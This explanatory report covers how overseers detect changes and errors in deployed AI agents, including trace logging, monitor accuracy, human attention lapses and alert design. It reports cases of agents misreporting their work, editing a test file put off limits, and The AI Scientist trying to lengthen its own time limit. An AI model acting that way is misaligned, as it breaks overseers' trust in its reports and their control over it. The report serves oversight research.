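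The early fault would have been very hard to find with test tasks. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time and 0.8% of its runs go to a faulty server. Even if all of those runs failed, the success rate would fall only to 89.3%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop would take about 28,000 runs before the fault and another 28,000 after. The real effect was probably smaller, since Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

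When the fault was at its peak, a much smaller test could have found it, but only if the test went through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic afterwards promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also developed tests that could better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar problem arose in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this one to three changes to the software around the model, not to a fault in the model or its API.

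- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, an update was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
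- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic removed it on 20 April because it made the agent worse at coding.

Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in the app, but most users kept the new default. Users got no such notice of the other two changes. A test of model identity through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the API was unaffected. Only tests of the complete agent could have revealed these changes.

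Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the word limit, but one of a wider set of tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. If the agent had scored 90% before the change, detecting a three-point fall would have taken 1,774 runs on each side of the change. The reasoning bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and because an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions staff tested. Another clue was that some users' usage limits ran out faster than expected, which Anthropic believes the bug also caused.

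InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, collected more systematic evidence by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account described similar symptoms but did not confirm all her claims. Such measures can reveal a change in how an agent works before its success rate has clearly fallen.

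### Why complaints are also weak evidence

Users noticed these changes first because they try far more kinds of work than any test set contains. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of quality, since it can also rise when more people use the agent, when they give it harder work, or when they read that others are dissatisfied. Once people suspect a decline, they may also blame it for failures they would previously have put down to bad luck.

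An overseer would need to know how many complaints a healthy agent produces and how many people are using it. Even then, complaints can conflict. When several faults affect different users at different times, as happened at Anthropic in both years, the reports look like random variation.

Complaints become much more useful when they include an example that staff can reproduce. In October 2025, the Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it. Tibo explains that this let them check whether reports clustered around one server or version. Privacy rules can limit this kind of investigation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

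### When test tasks differ from real work

A fixed set of tasks can show steady results while the agent's real work gets worse. Most tests start with a new session, so they would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Short tasks also miss problems that appear only after the harness has condensed a long conversation several times. An overseer can catch more of these problems by copying test tasks from recent real jobs, including some that resume old sessions.

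A provider could identify monitoring requests and answer only those with the original model, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" would be easy to spot. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, for instance by following rules more carefully than usual. Test tasks should therefore look like ordinary requests and arrive through the same harness and account.

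The overseer should also replace tasks occasionally, because users' work changes and developers may tune an agent to familiar tests. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a switch could look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Running both sets for a few weeks before retiring the old one gives the new tasks their own baseline.

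## What do an agent's logs record, and who can read them in time?

Test tasks can show that an agent's behaviour has changed on average, but an overseer has to read the trace of a real run to find out what happened in it. How much the overseer can learn from the trace depends on which fields the harness recorded and who wrote them.

### One short trace, field by field

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts and to leave the test file alone. The invented trace below follows the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what programs do. Each row is a span, the record of one operation with a start and an end.

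| Span | Start | Operation | Content | Model requested | Model that answered | Tokens in / out | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:00 | Run the agent | The user's instruction | A | | | |
| 2 | 14:02:01 | Query the model | Requests a test run | A | A | 3,100 / 60 | Tool call |
| 3 | 14:02:05 | Run a tool | Three tests fail | | | | |
| 4 | 14:02:43 | Query the model | Requests an edit and a second test run | A | B | 4,000 / 210 | Tool call |
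| 5 | 14:02:52 | Run a tool | Saves a change to auth.test.ts | | | | |
| 6 | 14:02:53 | Run a tool | All tests pass | | | | |
| 7 | 14:03:29 | Query the model | Reports that it fixed the bug in auth.ts | A | B | 4,900 / 45 | Normal end |

A user who reads only the final message would think the job went well. The trace shows that another model took over at span 4, and that at span 5 the agent edited the file the user had put off limits.

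An overseer can count on few of these fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only the type of operation and the name of the provider. The other fields have weaker requirements:

| Field | Requirement | What it helps an overseer detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | If available | A model switch, when compared with the next field |
| Model that answered | Recommended | A model switch |
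| Messages, including tool calls and results | Opt-in | A step outside the task |
| Token counts | Recommended | A shortened conversation |
| Stop reason | Recommended | A response that broke off |
| Error type | Required if the operation ended in an error | A failed call |
| Conversation identifier | If available | Which spans belong together |

The times in a trace show which steps were slow, but they may not show a halt that is still going on, because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span only when its operation ends. If the test run in span 3 had hung, an engineer looking at the log half an hour later would have found only span 2. Span 1, which covers the whole run, would also be missing because the run had not ended. The log would look the same if the harness had crashed. Logging each call before it runs, which Joshi recommends for calls that can change something, would at least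 show that the test run had started.

Model names can mislead anyone who skims a list of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* titles each model query with the operation and the requested model. Span 4 would therefore be listed as a query to Model A, although Model B answered it. The provider's name may also be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, so the recording software has to infer the provider. The model that answered and the server's address are better evidence.

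The messages matter most for detecting a step outside the task, and the harness leaves them out unless someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also places tool results inside these opt-in messages. Teams have good reasons to leave them off, since messages can contain passwords or personal data and take up a lot of storage. But without them, span 5 might show the engineer only that the agent successfully used a file-editing tool for one second, and not which file it changed.

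Recording the system instructions is also opt-in. If an update adds an instruction to write less, as happened with Claude Code in April 2026, the trace may contain no record of the new wording. A version number for the agent would at least show when the change happened, but the application has to supply one.

Token counts are indirect evidence of compaction. In the example, the input grows from 3,100 to 4,900 tokens because each query includes the conversation so far. A sudden fall to 1,500 would suggest that the harness had condensed the conversation. A new model may divide text into tokens differently, so a small jump at span 4 would mean little.

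Without the stop reason, a final report cut off by the length limit after "all tests pass" could look complete, even if the agent would have gone on to name an exception. The error type field is empty when a command fails without reporting an error, so an empty field doesn't show that the command succeeded.

Finally, each span stores the identifier of its parent, which for spans 2 to 7 is span 1. If a sub-agent had made the edit, the parent of span 5 would be the sub-agent's own span. Without these identifiers, the work of several sub-agents becomes a single list sorted by time, and an overseer cannot tell which of them went off task. A job that continues over several sessions also needs a shared conversation identifier. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires one on every span that its agent timeline groups.

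### A standard that is still changing

With OpenTelemetry's format, overseers can search the records of different harnesses in the same way, but only if the harnesses use the same version of the format. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the provider field and changed how the format stores conversations. Earlier versions could create a separate event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. Later releases added records of document retrieval and counts of reasoning tokens.

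Software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old format by default until its operator chooses the new one. A company may therefore have two agents that store the provider's name in different fields. An alert that searches only for the new field would miss the agent that uses the old format, without showing an error.

The conventions now have their own repository, where they are still labelled "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. An engineer who updates the recording software should check that existing alerts still work.

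### Which records reach the overseer

A user with the agent's screen open can read each step as it happens. An engineer who relies on stored spans sees each one only after its operation ends, and the span for the whole run comes last. In a six-hour job, an alert based on that span could fire six hours after the first mistake.

Services with many runs often save money by keeping records of only a sample. The simplest method decides whether to keep a run when it starts, before anyone knows which model will answer or why the response will end. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that software should supply at the start because they can matter for the decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A rule that keeps one run in ten at random will lose about nine in ten of the runs with a model switch.

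A team can instead wait until a run has ended to decide whether to keep it, which lets the team keep every run with a switch, an error or an unusual stop reason. This takes more storage, because the team has to hold all the spans until then.

### Who wrote the record

In a trace, the harness records the times, tool calls and results, and the agent writes the final report. The model may also write out its reasoning. Systems outside the trace, such as a code repository, an online shop or a mail server, keep their own records.

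The harness's records are usually the most reliable part of the trace, because they do not depend on the model's account of what happened. They can still be incomplete, and an overseer can read too much into them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research task in which checks of a connection to an outside service passed. The checks had used responses stored earlier, so no request had reached the service, and the accurate record of a pass was not evidence that the connection worked.

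An agent might also be able to alter records that it can reach. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The time limit was a control rather than a log, but an agent with write access to its log files could change those too. Sending each record immediately to a machine where the agent cannot write removes this risk.

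The agent's own account is weaker evidence. In the example, the final message omits the edit to the test file, and the claim about auth.ts is false, since no span shows a change to that file. Such errors mislead the overseer even if the model did not intend to deceive.

Written reasoning has similar weaknesses. Passi and Singh, citing other research, call it "unstable evidence" that can be inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. An overseer can still use it as a lead. If the reasoning before span 4 included "the test expects the wrong value", that would explain the edit and show the overseer where to look. But an agent could also edit the test file without mentioning it in its reasoning.

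Records outside an agent's log can show whether the log is accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the error, while rereading the log entry would not.

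The history of a code repository could show that auth.test.ts changed, but not which model decided to change it. If the agent works through the user's account, the history may list the user as the author. The overseer then has to match times in the repository history with those in the agent's log, which is easier when the agent has its own account.

### What people find when they read traces

Traces quickly become too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. To reach this one answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

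Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of whether people can find errors in such material. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard display, which lists every step and adds summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right figure. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and several had doubts about a step but decided not to check it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and chose to trust it anyway.

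The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 390 seconds |
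| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, which suggests another cause. A flowchart shows that the agent visited a sensible website and read the right page, but it can hide that the agent copied the wrong number.

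For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
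| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one. They still missed 11 wrong answers with the new display, and were more confident when they did.

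The green check marks in the display may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark. The study had so few participants that most of the measured effects are uncertain, and there may have been no gain in speed.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement on an easier task. The AgentGUI interface shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office, with separate views for its activity, time use, files and commands. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one participant's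 score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down.

The study tested how well people look up information in a recorded trace. The quiz specified what to find and indicated where to look, but an overseer who has to notice a change in a live run gets neither kind of help. AgentGUI might still shorten an investigation once someone suspects a problem, particularly one involving files, since it saved 74 seconds per question about files.

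### What programs find when they read traces

A program can read every trace, but language models also struggle with long ones. TRAIL (2025), an early benchmark, tested whether models could locate errors in raw agent traces. Even the leading models found only a small fraction of the errors, according to Zhao, Sohn and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues published a harder kind of test, AgentMonBench, in October 2026. It measures whether a monitoring model can find decisions that a user would want to check, even when nothing has visibly failed. It has three sets of 100 examples, all from software engineering.

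- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to that point and has to identify the decision. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.
- SilentSwap uses code with five deliberate departures from its documentation, none of which makes an existing test fail.
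- SpecGAP removes several requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text does not cover.

FeedbackTrace is the only set that involves reading an agent's trace. The researchers tested eight models, first on the raw material and then with a method that groups related evidence into a graph before the model reads it. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the monitors located the right evidence. Each set has its own scoring rule, so scores can't be compared across rows.

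| Set | Raw material | With the evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| FeedbackTrace | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| SilentSwap | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| SpecGAP | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

A FeedbackTrace score of 0.55 means the monitor pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 55 of the 100 sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 reached this score on raw traces and 0.61 with the graph. Even with the graph, the best monitors missed the relevant evidence in about four sessions out of ten. The score does not measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms, which would matter a great deal in ordinary use.

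Across three of the models, the average score on raw traces fell from 0.67 in the shortest third of the sessions to 0.42 in the longest third. Automated monitoring therefore works worst on the long runs that people are least likely to read. The graph raised the score on those long runs by about 0.11.

A monitor might direct an overseer to the right tool call but give the wrong reason for concern. On raw traces, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.51 for describing the decision in a way that matched the user's later objection. With the graph, it found relevant evidence more often but described the decision no better.

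Programs that read logs do better when they can check for something specific. AgentGUI's automated manager splits a task into criteria and checks each one against the trace and the files. In a preliminary experiment, small models had to create 15 files from synthetic patient records. One audit raised a 4-billion-parameter model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the experiment does not show whether the manager would have noticed errors in their contents.

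### Reading afterwards or watching live

Passi and Singh compared both approaches in fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, published in July 2026. They followed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

One task used video of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, so the laboratory first counted the run as a success. When the team reviewed the run, it found the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A check of the output alone would have missed this shortcut, which could have given a badly wrong answer with a less typical fly.

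Reviewing a finished run gives the overseer time to reconstruct such steps, but the agent has already acted. That matters little if the laboratory can repeat the analysis, but much more if the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

Watching live could prevent such harm, but Passi and Singh argue that it is harder because the overseer faces the same mass of information while the agent's plan keeps changing. They recommend showing a few task-specific signs instead of every action. For example, the laboratory's lead researcher on the project checks a plot of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise alternately, and if they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

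Even a good sign can fail to reveal a small error. Python indexes arrays from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

The fieldwork gives stronger evidence about reviewing runs than about watching them live. The laboratory's staff did not observe their agents continuously, so nobody measured how often such a plot would lead someone to intervene in time. In the one relevant case from the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent assumed that the family visiting the aquarium did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed, one after Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

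An overseer can watch live for a few events that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, and review the rest afterwards. The harness can pause before those events so that the overseer doesn't have to be watching at the right moment to notice them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 14 requires the same systems to have a stop function.

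Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. These duties start on the same dates as the stop requirement.

The Act lists specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems' logs must include when each use started and ended and who verified the results. For an agent that ranks job applicants, the Act does not specify whether the log must name the model that answered or include tool results. The log must serve the purposes in Article 12, but a company could still find after a complaint that it had not recorded the messages needed to explain a ranking.

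The six-month minimum can also be too short. If an applicant complains after eight months, the company may already have deleted the trace. The deployer's duty covers only the logs it controls, and the provider may hold the most useful ones. Passi and Singh advise organisations to require access to the logs of any incident, and to agree how long the provider will keep them, before adopting an agent. They also advise naming the people who may inspect traces and halt the agent, and giving them working time to do it.

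## How reliably do people notice, and do alerts help?

An overseer with a complete log and enough time to read it can still accept bad work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a coding agent hands over work that looks finished.

Their 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In each task the agent wrote one function. The participant could read and edit the code, run it with other inputs, question the agent, and run a set of ready-made checks. The code had to pass these checks before the participant could hand it over, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functionality. Every participant had two tasks of each kind:

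| Kind of task | The agent's code | Ready-made checks | Tasks with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | 72 |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | 71 |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that reveals the problem | 71 |

Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that caused no check to fail. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds on a bill instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a non-zero balance.

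Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks they did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, and in 40 they tested a risk specific to the task. Of these specific tests, 35 produced evidence of the defect. Participants overlooked that evidence five times, and four times they recognised a defect but failed to repair it.

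Participants also rarely knew they had missed something. Of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, 34 were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. Their average confidence on silent defects then barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, but the share of those defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their tests better.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. They also spent more of their time on the resolved defects without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so a longer review does not guarantee a better one.

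Eye tracking and a smartwatch did not reliably indicate good oversight. Across all participants, those who resolved a defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute than those who missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other fixed their gaze on more points per minute with the defect they resolved. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

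People may pay closer attention for a short time after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved one defect in 8% of cases and another in 75%. Over the whole study, they did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

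The coding setting also limits how far the results apply. Participants had written requirements to test against, which many overseers lack, and two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so suspicion was often justified. On the other hand, one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Skill seems to matter, since beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven members. The study tested judgement of finished work, so it did not measure how quickly someone would notice a halt or a change of model during a run.

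### Why attention lapses

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth studied the problem because radar operators were missing submarines on long wartime patrols. In an experiment he published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

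The closest test with an AI agent is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

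This looks like Mackworth's decline but may have a different cause. The testers were answering questions rather than watching a display, so they may have formed a habit of clicking "approve". The article does not report how often they rejected safe commands, and the hit rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start.

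Rarity itself makes people miss more targets. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed much of this increase to a stricter criterion, meaning that people who seldom find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

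In most experiments with agents, the problems people are meant to catch are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, participants rejected 45% of the unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, rejected 13.6% of those commands. Rarity could explain part of the gap, but the people and the tasks also differed, and neither study varied how often unsafe requests appeared.

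People also check less when a system has been working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low.

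For agents, the evidence on growing reliance comes mainly from interviews and usage data. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment, and one described checking the system's work at first, then letting it continue after deciding it was doing a good job. The drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct task fits this account, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Checking less can be sensible, since an agent that has done a task correctly a hundred times needs less scrutiny than a new one, but the overseer then risks missing a later change in the agent's behaviour.

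An organisation can test its own overseers by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 runs a day, two of which contain a planted change. If she catches 45 of the 60 changes planted over 30 days, her hit rate is 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. The planted cases also make changes less rare, which may keep her criterion from drifting. They must be harmless, as in Anthropic's test, and they take up reviewing time. The same paper suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

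### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use Claude Code outside a laboratory. It found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase may come from seeing fewer approval prompts, because a user who is prompted before each action can refuse it there instead of interrupting.

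These figures cannot show how reliably people notice problems, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Interrupting 9% of turns could be excellent supervision if 10% needed it, but if 30% did, users missed most of them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently than other users since their first session.

Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, attributing 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much. Users therefore do notice apparent halts, but the data do not include how long they waited or how many of those agents were working normally.

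An agent can also stop and ask for input itself, so the overseer doesn't have to notice that it's needed. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped because it lacked passwords or access in 12% of cases and to request approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

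Many organisations still let their agents run only briefly before a person steps in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent contact makes it less likely that a halt will go unnoticed for long, but it also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Watching several agents at once

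In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel, most often three. Ten arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, and some watched for a spinning icon to stop. Participants still missed stalled agents. Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but participants missed these signals most consistently. One described coming across another session that was "stuck there".

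The researchers then built a dashboard that shows each agent as a card. A card turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. Sixteen developers worked on two small projects for 20 minutes each, one with the dashboard and one with their usual kind of tools.

| Measure | Usual tools | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
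| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people felt able to supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Participants also reported that keeping track took less effort, but the system included a planning tool that helped them divide up the work, so the improvement can't be attributed to the alerts alone. Participants did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard can help someone get to the right window sooner, but they still have to understand what the agent has done. If people run more agents because they have a dashboard, each agent may get less attention than before.

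Long and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the developers accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit alert.

### Why most alerts about rare changes are false

People may ignore alerts for a good reason, which is that most alerts can be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a service completes 100,000 agent runs a month, and the agent has changed in a way that matters in 100 of them. A monitor that detects 95% of the changed runs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others would produce 95 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

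1. The agent has changed in 100 runs, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
2. The other 99,900 runs are normal, and the monitor flags 2% of them, or 1,998.
3. The overseer receives 2,093 alerts, of which 95 are correct. That is 4.5%, or about one in 22.

Each alert is still informative, because it raises the probability of a change from 0.1% to 4.5%. But an overseer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 95% of the time and would miss every change. People in the trace-reading study took roughly four minutes to identify a wrong answer. At four minutes per alert, an overseer would need about 140 hours a month to investigate them all.

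Better detection would hardly help, since even if a monitor caught all 100 changes, only 4.8% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to 49%.

### What a second check gains and costs

A second check can examine only the runs that the monitor has flagged. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real changes in those runs. The number of false alarms it lets through then depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. The table compares a second check that lets through 5% of the false alarms with one that lets through half of them because it reads the same misleading evidence.

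| | Monitor alone | With a largely independent second check | With a similar second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| False alerts | 1,998 | 100 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4.5% | 43% | 7% |
| Missed changes | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Time to review all alerts | 140 hours | 12 hours | 72 hours |

The independent check removes about 1,900 false alerts, but it raises the number of changes the service misses from five to 24 a month. The similar check causes just as many extra misses and removes far fewer false alerts. A second model is likely to be closer to the similar check if it reads the same trace with the same instructions, and more likely to be independent if it looks at other evidence, such as the records of the system the agent acted on.

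A team that worries more about missed changes than false alerts can apply both checks to every run and raise an alert if either detects a change. If the checks are independent, this would catch 99 of the 100 changes but produce about 6,900 false alerts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off in a working product. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run. A quick first stage outputs a single word and tends towards blocking. A slower second stage uses reasoning to check the actions flagged by the first.

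| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct if it ran alone, compared with about 17% for the two stages together. For every 100,000 actions, adding the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrong blocks but let through ten more dangerous actions. The miss rate is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

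In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

A false alarm causes little disruption in this design because the block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way. The system notifies the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm that wakes an engineer at night is much more disruptive.

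Some systems also need less human review than others to be equally reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### When to alert a person and when to halt the agent

An alert leaves the agent running until someone responds. Halting the agent automatically prevents further harm in the meantime, but it also stops good work whenever the alarm is false. With the monitor alone, there are 21 false alerts for every correct one, so an automatic halt would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevented were more than 21 times as bad as an unnecessary halt. With the independent second check, the harm would need to be only about 1.3 times as bad.

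Partnership on AI proposes three factors for deciding how much real-time monitoring an agent needs:

- Stakes are the seriousness of a failure. They are high when an agent handles sensitive data, affects someone's health or can create legal liability, and low when it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to undo, while work in a test environment is easy to discard.
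- Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed workflow.

A small company could turn these factors into rules for its office agent:

| Action | Stakes and reversibility | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a meeting | Low stakes, easy to correct | Keep a log and review a sample |
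| Changes a test copy of the website | Low stakes, reversible | Alert someone if the work looks unusual, but let it continue |
| Sends a customer a binding quotation | High stakes, hard to withdraw | Wait for approval |
| Starts deleting customer records unexpectedly | High stakes, irreversible | Halt first, then alert someone |

What the agent can do determines how widely the company must apply such rules. If the agent can use only the meeting calendar, the company doesn't need a rule about customer records. If it can find and combine tools by itself, the company has to monitor every route to those records, including ones nobody expected it to use.

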